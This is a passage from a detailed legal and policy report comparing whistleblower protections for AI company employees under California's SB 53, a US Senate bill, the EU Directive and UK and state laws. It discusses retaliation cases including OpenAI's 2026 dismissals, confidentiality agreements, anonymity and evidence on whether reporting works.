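The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents or a huge cyberattack that a person directed. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths might qualify, if a court considered 1% "material", but a near certainty of 40 deaths would not, even though the expected number of deaths is four times as high.

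The Senate bill uses almost the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", but omits the catastrophic threshold and adds dangers to national security. Federal employees have long had protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010), a federal appeals court considered a warning from the head of the US Park Police that too few officers were patrolling a busy road. The court weighed how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be, and ruled that the warning qualified, although traffic accidents cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

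The bill protects people who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than just the danger itself. An engineer who went to a regulator on the day the company discovered a flaw might have to explain why they believed the company would not fix it. Raising the problem internally first and keeping a record of the reply would be safer.

The Directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger will often be a breach. The main uncertainty is about models that a company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a report about such a model would qualify.

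British law protects reports of a likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual", so one person at risk is enough. New York and Illinois also protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's general rule. An early version had its own clause protecting employees of large developers, which Whistleblower Network News described in *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). That clause required a "substantial risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so employees probably lost little when it was removed.

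### What to believe and whom to tell

These laws require the reporter's belief to be reasonable, but not necessarily correct. Ganz and Koch would judge reasonableness by what someone with similar expertise would have thought in the same position.

Under SB 53, an employee may report through the developer's anonymous internal process if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the process as the law intends, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

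Protection can depend on who receives the report. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General, even if the danger involves no violation of law, and the employee may use the office's existing whistleblower hotline. The Act does not protect the same report to the state's emergency office, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. A report to a member of Congress may also be unprotected, because the member may not count as a "federal authority". The Senate bill avoids that doubt by naming Congress.

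Article 6 of the Directive protects people who report breaches to EU bodies, so it should cover people who use the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. Employees in New York are generally expected to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

Britain has a list of regulators that can receive reports on particular subjects, but none appears to be responsible for the safety of AI models in general. An engineer could take a data protection problem to the Information Commissioner. To report a dangerous model to the government's AI Security Institute, they would probably have to meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to recipients that aren't on the list. These include that the engineer reasonably believes the information is substantially true, and that it is reasonable in the circumstances to tell the institute.

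### Which acts count as retaliation

The Directive's list of retaliatory acts includes dismissal, demotion, a transfer of duties, lower pay, harassment, damage to a person's reputation and blacklisting. The Senate bill covers threats, blacklisting and treatment after the job has ended, such as a call warning another laboratory not to hire the person. British law forbids any "detriment", which courts interpret broadly.

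SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating but does not define retaliation. Courts will probably apply the test from other California employment cases, which is whether the employer's action materially affected the person's job. That test could be hard to apply to some punishments peculiar to AI companies. For example, if a developer cut a safety researcher's share of computing power after a report, the researcher would keep the same title and salary but might no longer be able to run experiments.

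Companies sometimes punish the wrong person, for example by dismissing an engineer they mistakenly think wrote an anonymous report. SB 53 and the Senate bill protect people who have made a disclosure, so neither clearly covers that engineer. California's general whistleblower law does, because it also applies when the employer believes that an employee disclosed something or might do so.

### Who must prove what

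Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so many cases depend on who has to prove the reason for a decision. Suppose a safety engineer in California tells the Attorney General on 1 March that a developer published a false safety report. On 1 April the developer dismisses the engineer for poor performance. Under the text of SB 53 at FindLaw, the case would run like this:

1. The engineer shows that they made a protected disclosure and that the developer then dismissed them.
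2. The engineer shows that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. It doesn't have to be the main one. Good performance reviews until March would help, as would a message from a manager complaining about the report.
3. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.
4. If it can't, the engineer wins.

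The standard of proof in step 3 can change the outcome. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the developer would win under the normal civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not. It should lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the claim must be highly probable.

The Senate bill takes its burden of proof from a federal law on aviation safety. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same standard, and in Murray v. UBS (2024) the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that Act doesn't have to prove the employer intended to retaliate. The same reading would probably apply to AI workers if the bill passed.

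California's general whistleblower law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut this. The engineer in the example alleged a breach of the law and was dismissed 31 days later, so they could rely on the presumption. It is less clear whether someone who reported only a danger could rely on it, because that protection comes from a separate section in SB 53.

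The Directive is more generous to the engineer, who would have to prove only that they made the report and were dismissed. The court would presume that the two were connected, and the employer would then have to show that it had justified grounds for the dismissal. If the evidence on the employer's motive were evenly balanced, the engineer should win.

In Britain, whistleblower law makes a dismissal unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for it. If a report contributed to a dismissal but poor performance was the main reason, the employee could therefore lose a dismissal claim on evidence that would satisfy step 2 in California. The employer usually has to prove its reason, but employees with less than two years' service, who cannot bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, must prove that the disclosure was the reason. That threshold is due to fall to six months in January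 2027. For punishments short of dismissal, the disclosure need only have had a material influence on the employer's decision.

Reporting anonymously makes it harder for an employer to retaliate, because the employer doesn't know who sent the report. But if the employer correctly guesses who did and retaliates, the employee has to show that it had guessed. People who report anonymously would be wise to keep proof of what they sent and when.

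### What a successful claimant receives

SB 53 lets an employee ask a court to stop retaliation before trial. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The court's order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could be the most valuable remedy for foreign engineers on a common US work visa, who generally have no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change their status. Ganz and Koch recommend giving whistleblowers in this position temporary permission to stay.

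Lawyers disagree about whether SB 53 also provides for damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that it does. The whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government say that the Act doesn't expressly authorise compensation for economic harm or distress. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the ambiguity will cause further litigation.

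The critics have the stronger reading on the narrow point, because the section mentions court orders and legal fees but not damages. The Labor Code expressly preserves claims for damages under the chapter that contains the general whistleblower law, but SB 53's section is in a different chapter. However, SB 53's remedies are in addition to those under other state laws. An employee who reported a breach could claim under the general law, and one who reported only a danger could argue that the dismissal violated public policy, which is a separate ground for damages in California. Most claimants with a good case would probably recover their losses, but after a longer and more expensive dispute than necessary.

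The fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

The Senate bill would be much more expensive for employers. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The amount depends heavily on whether lost pay includes equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity and around $550,000 without it. Ganz and Koch think employees could probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but they want this written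 into law.

The bill would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. SB 53 has no such clause. The bill allows employees up to six years to sue, or three from when they learned the important facts, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor and wait up to 180 days for a decision. The aviation law that governs those complaints sets a deadline of 90 days after the retaliation, so an employee who read only the longer limits might lose the case by waiting.

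The Directive requires countries to provide interim relief and full compensation, but leaves the details to national law. British tribunals can award uncapped compensation and can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed worker until the hearing. The worker has to apply for that order within seven days of the dismissal, which leaves little time to find a lawyer.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

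At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

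The researchers dispute this. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).
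- Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

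Balesni's and Wang's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary that sides with the researchers. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

None of these accounts describes a report to a regulator. If the researchers' only relevant disclosures were to outside evaluators, most of the laws would give them little protection. The table is based on the assumption that a researcher worked where the law applies and told METR about a danger or breach that the law covers.

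| Law | Would telling METR count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Probably not | METR is not a public authority, and an investigator is not normally the company's reporting channel |
| SB 53 | No | METR is not on the list of recipients |
| Senate bill | Arguably | The list includes people "working for the employer" with authority to investigate |
| New York | Probably not | The law covers supervisors and public bodies |
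| Illinois | Possibly | General state law includes some supervisors at organisations that have a contract with the employer |
| United Kingdom | Possibly | Using a procedure that the employer authorised counts as telling the employer |

Under the Senate bill, a METR investigator was arguably working for OpenAI, because OpenAI asked METR to investigate. OpenAI could answer that it hired METR precisely because METR is independent. This argument is not available under SB 53, which protects a report to a colleague only if that colleague is an employee.

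British law fits Korbak's account best. If OpenAI had authorised him to share information with METR, a court could treat his disclosures to METR as disclosures to OpenAI. The case would then depend on whether he stayed within the procedure, which is close to what the two sides dispute.

The researchers in California might have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. If one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, for example, California's general law would expressly protect that disclosure even if making it was part of their job. SB 53's section on catastrophic danger doesn't address disclosures made as part of a job. The researcher would then have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed anyone who handled information in the same way. Its treatment of employees who made similar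 mistakes outside safety work would be important evidence.

Lawmakers should close the gap in protection for employees who speak to evaluators. Shortly before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. An evaluator can learn much less if employees risk their jobs by answering its questions fully. Lawmakers could protect disclosures to evaluators the developer has engaged, provided the evaluator has agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. That would address most of the companies' legitimate worry about leaks.

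### The disputed dismissal in January

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

If she had told a supervisor that the launch would break the law, California's general whistleblower law would have covered her, and a dismissal within 90 days would have created a presumption of retaliation. If she had warned only that it might harm children, SB 53 would almost certainly not have helped, because the harm would not have come from a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that escaped control. The Senate bill might have covered that warning if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to respond to a specific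 danger. Under any of these laws, OpenAI could defend itself by proving that it dismissed her for the alleged discrimination and would have done so even if she had not objected.

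## Confidentiality agreements, secrecy and anonymity

A ban on retaliation does little for an engineer who doesn't report a danger because they believe a contract forbids it. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, such as the test results of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Either can silence people even if it is never tested in court, since few will risk their savings to find out whether a clause is valid.

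### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with both kinds of term. According to Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Whistleblower Network News quoted Piper as saying that someone might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public paper was poor.

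The exit documents also put at risk employees' vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues say that he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity and that the company backed down after the press coverage.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that its exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, which he said he hadn't known about and which "should never have been something we had in any documents". This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a threat can silence people who believe it even if the company never carries it out.

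OpenAI then emailed some former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaint or was still obliged to keep quiet.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to:

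- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who loses an argument may conclude that the process has failed. The letter partly addresses this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. It doesn't define "adequate" or set a deadline, whereas the EU's Whistleblower Directive includes a deadline in its rules on going public.

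In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), their lawyer alleged that the agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) wrote that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action, so the allegation that OpenAI broke the law remains unproven. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October.

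### What company policies allow in 2026

Under the current policy, which OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, staff may report to an outside authority without notifying the company. The policy lists the SEC, Congress and, for breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety problems, the California Attorney General's hotline. These terms are very different from those the whistleblowers described in 2024.

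The outside authorities in the policy are all public bodies, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to other third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Staff who talk to an independent evaluator therefore have to rely on whatever permission their job gives them. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October disagree about what permission the researchers' jobs gave them.

Under its internal process, OpenAI examines safety concerns less thoroughly than reports of misconduct. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to reply within two business days and investigate. If the report concerns AI safety, the compliance team mainly checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and the policy says this is not a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks executives knowingly accepted too much risk might therefore learn only that the executives knew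 about the risk.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, but finds no appeal process and no binding language that would make the policy's promises enforceable beyond existing law. The policy also omits the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though AIWI notes that OpenAI may provide them anyway.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. AIWI reports that outside evaluators also seem able to use the reporting channel, which is useful because most whistleblower laws don't cover them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by late January 2026.

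The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies out of ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received full marks for explaining how to report externally, Meta received five and xAI three. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, received zero. Google had the highest overall average, at 4.9.

A company with a reasonable policy may still not tolerate criticism. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its policy scores. In 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a critical memoir. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, so such an agreement may not prevent testimony to Congress.

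*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds two commitments. Signatories must remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year, and they must not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The code counts legal action as retaliation, so a signatory that sued an engineer for breaching a confidentiality agreement by making such a report would break the second commitment.

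Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Code isn't legally binding, and an employee probably couldn't sue under it. It matters mainly because the AI Office can consider a broken promise when judging whether a developer has complied with the AI Act.

### Which agreements give way to a report

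Several laws override confidentiality agreements, but each covers only some reports.

| Rule | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation despite an agreement | Doesn't cover a danger with no link to securities law |
| US trade-secret immunity | Giving a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law | Doesn't cover foreign authorities or lawful dangers |
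| SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the listed recipients | Covers mainly risk staff |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Disclosing confidential information that the reporter reasonably believes is necessary to reveal a breach | Covers only breaches of EU law |

Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can violate the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed the matter without permission, although the SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to waive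 whistleblower awards, similar to the waiver that OpenAI's critics alleged.

The trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code protects people, including employees, contractors and consultants, from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that doesn't can still sue an employee who leaks secrets elsewhere, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from them under the federal statute.

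Suppose the San Francisco engineer from the earlier example has a log showing that the developer's safety report was false. If the engineer sends the log to California's Attorney General in confidence, the immunity should apply, because a false report may break SB 53. It wouldn't apply if the engineer sent the log to the EU's AI Office, because the immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States. An American engineer might therefore do better to describe the log to the AI Office and let it demand the original.

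The engineer's protection is less certain when a danger breaks no law. SB 53 bars a developer from using a rule or contract to stop risk staff from reporting such a danger to the Attorney General. But the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, so the engineer would have to argue that SB 53's ban also defeats a trade-secret claim. A court might well agree, since the ban would otherwise have little effect. Other employees have a weaker argument, because California's general whistleblower law contains an exception for trade secrets.

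Under Article 21 of the Directive, whistleblowers who meet its conditions aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and their disclosure of trade secrets counts as lawful. They also aren't liable for obtaining the information unless doing so was a crime in itself, such as hacking. Under Article 24, nobody can sign these rights away. In Britain, an agreement is similarly void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

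None of these rules allows an employee to copy everything. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its systems as theft "unless protected by law", and an engineer who takes 10,000 files to prove one false statement gives the company a strong argument that the law doesn't protect the copying. Taking only the relevant log, or noting where officials can find it, is much safer.

### What companies have good reason to keep secret

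In announcing the 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security. This argument is serious because a competitor or a hostile government could use stolen weights immediately, and a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals until the company fixed the safeguard. The Right to Warn letter accepts that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

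The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. As in the dispute over SB 53, this is a weak objection to confidential reports to a regulator. Regulators routinely receive trade secrets from the companies they investigate, and Article 16 of the Directive forbids them to use or disclose trade secrets they receive from a whistleblower beyond what follow-up requires. Protecting trade secrets also can't justify a lifelong ban on criticising public research.

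Companies can reasonably worry about the regulator's security, since an inbox containing evidence from every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers. A regulator that wants detailed reports needs to protect the information in them at least as well as the companies do.

### Dangerous details and classified work

A reporter can often leave out the most dangerous material. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the report can identify the model version, the test date and where the company stores the transcript. Officials can then use their existing powers to demand the transcript, so nobody needs to send the instructions through a web form.

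The company might alter the transcript before officials ask for it. The reporter can make changes detectable by sending officials a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, so if the file officials later receive has the same code, it is the file the reporter saw. For a long file, the code reveals practically nothing about the contents. A hash can't recover a deleted file, however, and the company's logs may show who calculated it.

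If officials do need the material itself, they should arrange delivery before the reporter sends anything. The reporter might hand over an encrypted drive in person, for example, and someone qualified to judge the contents could read it on a computer with no internet connection. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving AI reports have access to technical experts. Those experts also need permission to see any weapons material.

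Reporting classified information is harder still, because disclosing it to the wrong official can be a crime even if the official works for a regulator. The Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the American rules in the table don't authorise disclosing it to someone without clearance. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that several leading developers have dropped their bans on military work, so the problem may affect more AI staff than before.

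The United States has a separate reporting route for intelligence work. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw during a classified test might be able to use this route, but only if the problem relates to an intelligence activity. To find out who may lawfully receive a report about other classified work, the engineer would need to ask the responsible department's inspector general or a lawyer with clearance.

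### What an encrypted inbox can and cannot hide

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a report on its way to the regulator. An anonymous inbox, such as the AI Office's, also replaces the sender's name with login details. A well-designed system doesn't keep the sender's internet address either. OpenAI says it can't access metadata (information about a message, such as when and from where someone sent it) from its own anonymous line that would identify the sender.

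An anonymous inbox can't erase the traces a reporter leaves elsewhere. A work laptop may record the visit to the regulator's website, and a file server may record who opened the test log. Conversations with an internal AI assistant may also be monitored. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a monitoring system reviews the full conversation history of its standard internal coding agents. An engineer who asked one of these agents to find evidence or edit a report could reveal the planned report to the company.

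Printing and email records led investigators to Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor who sent a classified document to a news website in 2017. The government found that six people had printed the document and that only Winner had emailed the website from a work computer, though about something else.

The content of a report can identify its author in the same way. For example, a developer might have 2,000 employees, ten of whom ran a biological weapons test that its model failed. Each row of the table adds a detail to an anonymous report.

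| Detail added | Possible authors | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a failed safety test | 2,000 | Almost nothing |
| The test concerned biological weapons | 120 | Records of one type of test |
| It took place on 12 March | 40 | One day's results |
| The model scored 71%, and the safety limit was 20% | 10 | One exact result |
| On 14 March a manager told people to leave the result out of the safety report | 4 | Who knew, and whom to interview |

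If the company guessed at random among the ten members of the team, it would have a 10% chance of being right, but it is unlikely to guess at random. Suppose one member had already objected to the release, and the company thinks that person is nine times as likely to have reported as each of the other nine. The company would then put the chance that it was that person at 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 50%. Being one of ten therefore protects a known critic much less than it protects the other members.

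Some details are worth including even though they make the reporter easier to identify. The score reduces the group of possible authors from 40 to ten, but it lets officials verify the central claim. Adding "I objected at the time" might reduce the group to one, and would give officials almost nothing they could check. A reporter should also be careful about forwarding a document, since a company can give each employee a copy with slightly different wording. A summary in the reporter's own words avoids this risk, though a distinctive writing style may also identify them.

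The developer usually sees the regulator's request for information before it sees the report, if it sees the report at all. For example, if officials know the exact score from a biological weapons test, they can request all such tests from January to March and look for the score themselves. The developer could then suspect any of the 120 people who knew about the tests, rather than only the ten who knew the score. This protects the reporter less if the developer ran only one test in those months.

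### When a regulator may reveal a name

In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive practices and asked it to keep his name secret. During the investigation, officials showed copies of some documents to the company, which used them to identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams, and a court convicted him of economic espionage.

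In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice held the Commission liable for not warning an informant when it learned that the company he had reported was considering criminal charges against him. The Court halved his damages, partly because he hadn't told officials that the documents he gave them could identify him. People who report a company should therefore mark the details that only a few people know and ask officials not to repeat them to the company.

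Article 16 of the Directive now requires authorities to get explicit consent before revealing the identity of a whistleblower, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone other than authorised staff. Authorities can disclose it without consent only if EU or national law requires this during an investigation or court case and disclosure is necessary and proportionate, for example so that the accused can mount a defence. They must first warn the whistleblower and explain their reasons in writing, unless this would endanger the investigation or case.

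A court is most likely to need the whistleblower's name if the case depends on their word. If one engineer's memory of a meeting is the only evidence that a manager suppressed a test, for example, the developer can fairly ask to question that engineer. The source's identity hardly matters if the regulator has the manager's email. Finding independent evidence early is therefore one of the best ways for a regulator to protect a source.

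In Roviaro v. United States (1957), the US Supreme Court similarly recognised the government's right to withhold an informer's name, but held that this right must give way if the name is essential to a fair trial. California's protection is less complete than the Directive's. The law behind the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline requires confidentiality during the initial review of a call, but doesn't clearly extend that duty to a later investigation. However, SB 53 exempts risk staff's reports from the state's public records law, so a developer can't get them through a public records request.

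If a whistleblower reports anonymously, the authority has no name to reveal. The Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous whistleblowers whom the employer later identifies, provided they met the usual conditions.

### Lawyers and independent intermediaries

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise serious concerns, even within the company. The company's own lawyers have a duty to the company, not to the employee. AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people probably report internally first. If 95% of whistleblowers did so, a 90% share of the cases would make internal reporting slightly safer than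 average.

A lawyer can work out which authority to approach, remove identifying details and pass on officials' questions while keeping the client's name secret. The federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation, so the client can usually show the lawyer the evidence. Under Article 20 of the Directive, EU countries must ensure that whistleblowers can get free, independent advice on their rights.

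Some engineers need a technical opinion more than a legal one. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask, for instance, whether a certain kind of test failure normally justifies delaying a release. The expert can answer only in general terms. An engineer who revealed trade secrets to get a better answer would probably fall outside the immunity, because the expert is neither a lawyer nor an official.

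An intermediary could also hold a report until a second person from the same company describes the same problem, then send both to the regulator. Neither person would have to approach the regulator alone, and the regulator would start with two witnesses. But if no one else came forward, the regulator would never receive the first report, so reports of urgent danger should go straight to the regulator.

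## Rewards and the evidence on whether reporting works

Nobody knows how many people at AI companies have seen something worth reporting, or how many of them kept quiet. No regulator appears to have published a count of reports received through a channel built for AI concerns, and California's first yearly figures aren't due until 2027. Most of the evidence on whether reporting works therefore comes from fraud and workplace safety.

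### What AI staff say about reporting

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. The core survey takes five minutes, and every question is optional, including the employer's name. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

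The results will need careful reading, because people with a grievance are probably more likely to take part. AIWI also has to check that anonymous respondents work at these companies. It does so partly by asking about small details that only insiders would know, and partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. But it also promises to collect no metadata, and a cautious employee may notice the inconsistency.

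The evidence so far comes mostly from interviews. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few interviews can't show how common these views are, but the second insider's fear is worth taking seriously because subtle retaliation is the hardest kind to prove in court.

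HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a poll of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses in general, rather than AI developers specifically. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns. If managers at AI developers are similarly optimistic, their accounts of their reporting systems are poor evidence of what staff think. That includes the company answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which record that policies protect people who report in good faith but can't show whether employees believe it.

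In a separate review of known cases, AIWI counted six named AI whistleblowers and 16 anonymous cases that became public through journalists. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in each case the company changed something. Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google and was pushed out, helped bring about the company's responsible AI unit. In another case the product stayed on sale, though the company later updated some of its safety features.

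The success rate of six out of six may overstate how often reporting works, because people whose reports achieved nothing are less likely to become well known. Success also required only "some form of company-level change", which doesn't establish that the product became safer.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the standard study of this question. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and credited employees with about 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also detected more than the SEC.

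Employees uncovered 41% of frauds in healthcare, against 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues put this difference down largely to money. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their employees can use the law more often. The comparison suggests that rewards encourage reporting, but healthcare was a small part of the sample and may differ from other industries in other ways.

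Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they were dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of reporting.

A study of detected frauds can't show how many remain hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought those clients under unusually close scrutiny from new auditors and others. They estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light, whether through whistleblowers, auditors or regulators.

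Reporting may also deter misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the 2010 law that created the SEC's reward programme. They compared companies newly exposed to such a law with companies already exposed to similar state laws because of the pension funds that owned their shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies, relative to the comparison group.

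In public health insurance, whistleblower suits seem to have saved much more money than they recovered. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis looked at Medicare spending after successful suits over particular kinds of overbilling. Settlements worth $1.9 billion were followed by an estimated $19 billion in savings over five years. He chose large, successful cases, so the ten-to-one ratio is probably too high for a typical report.

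### Retaliation costs and internal reports

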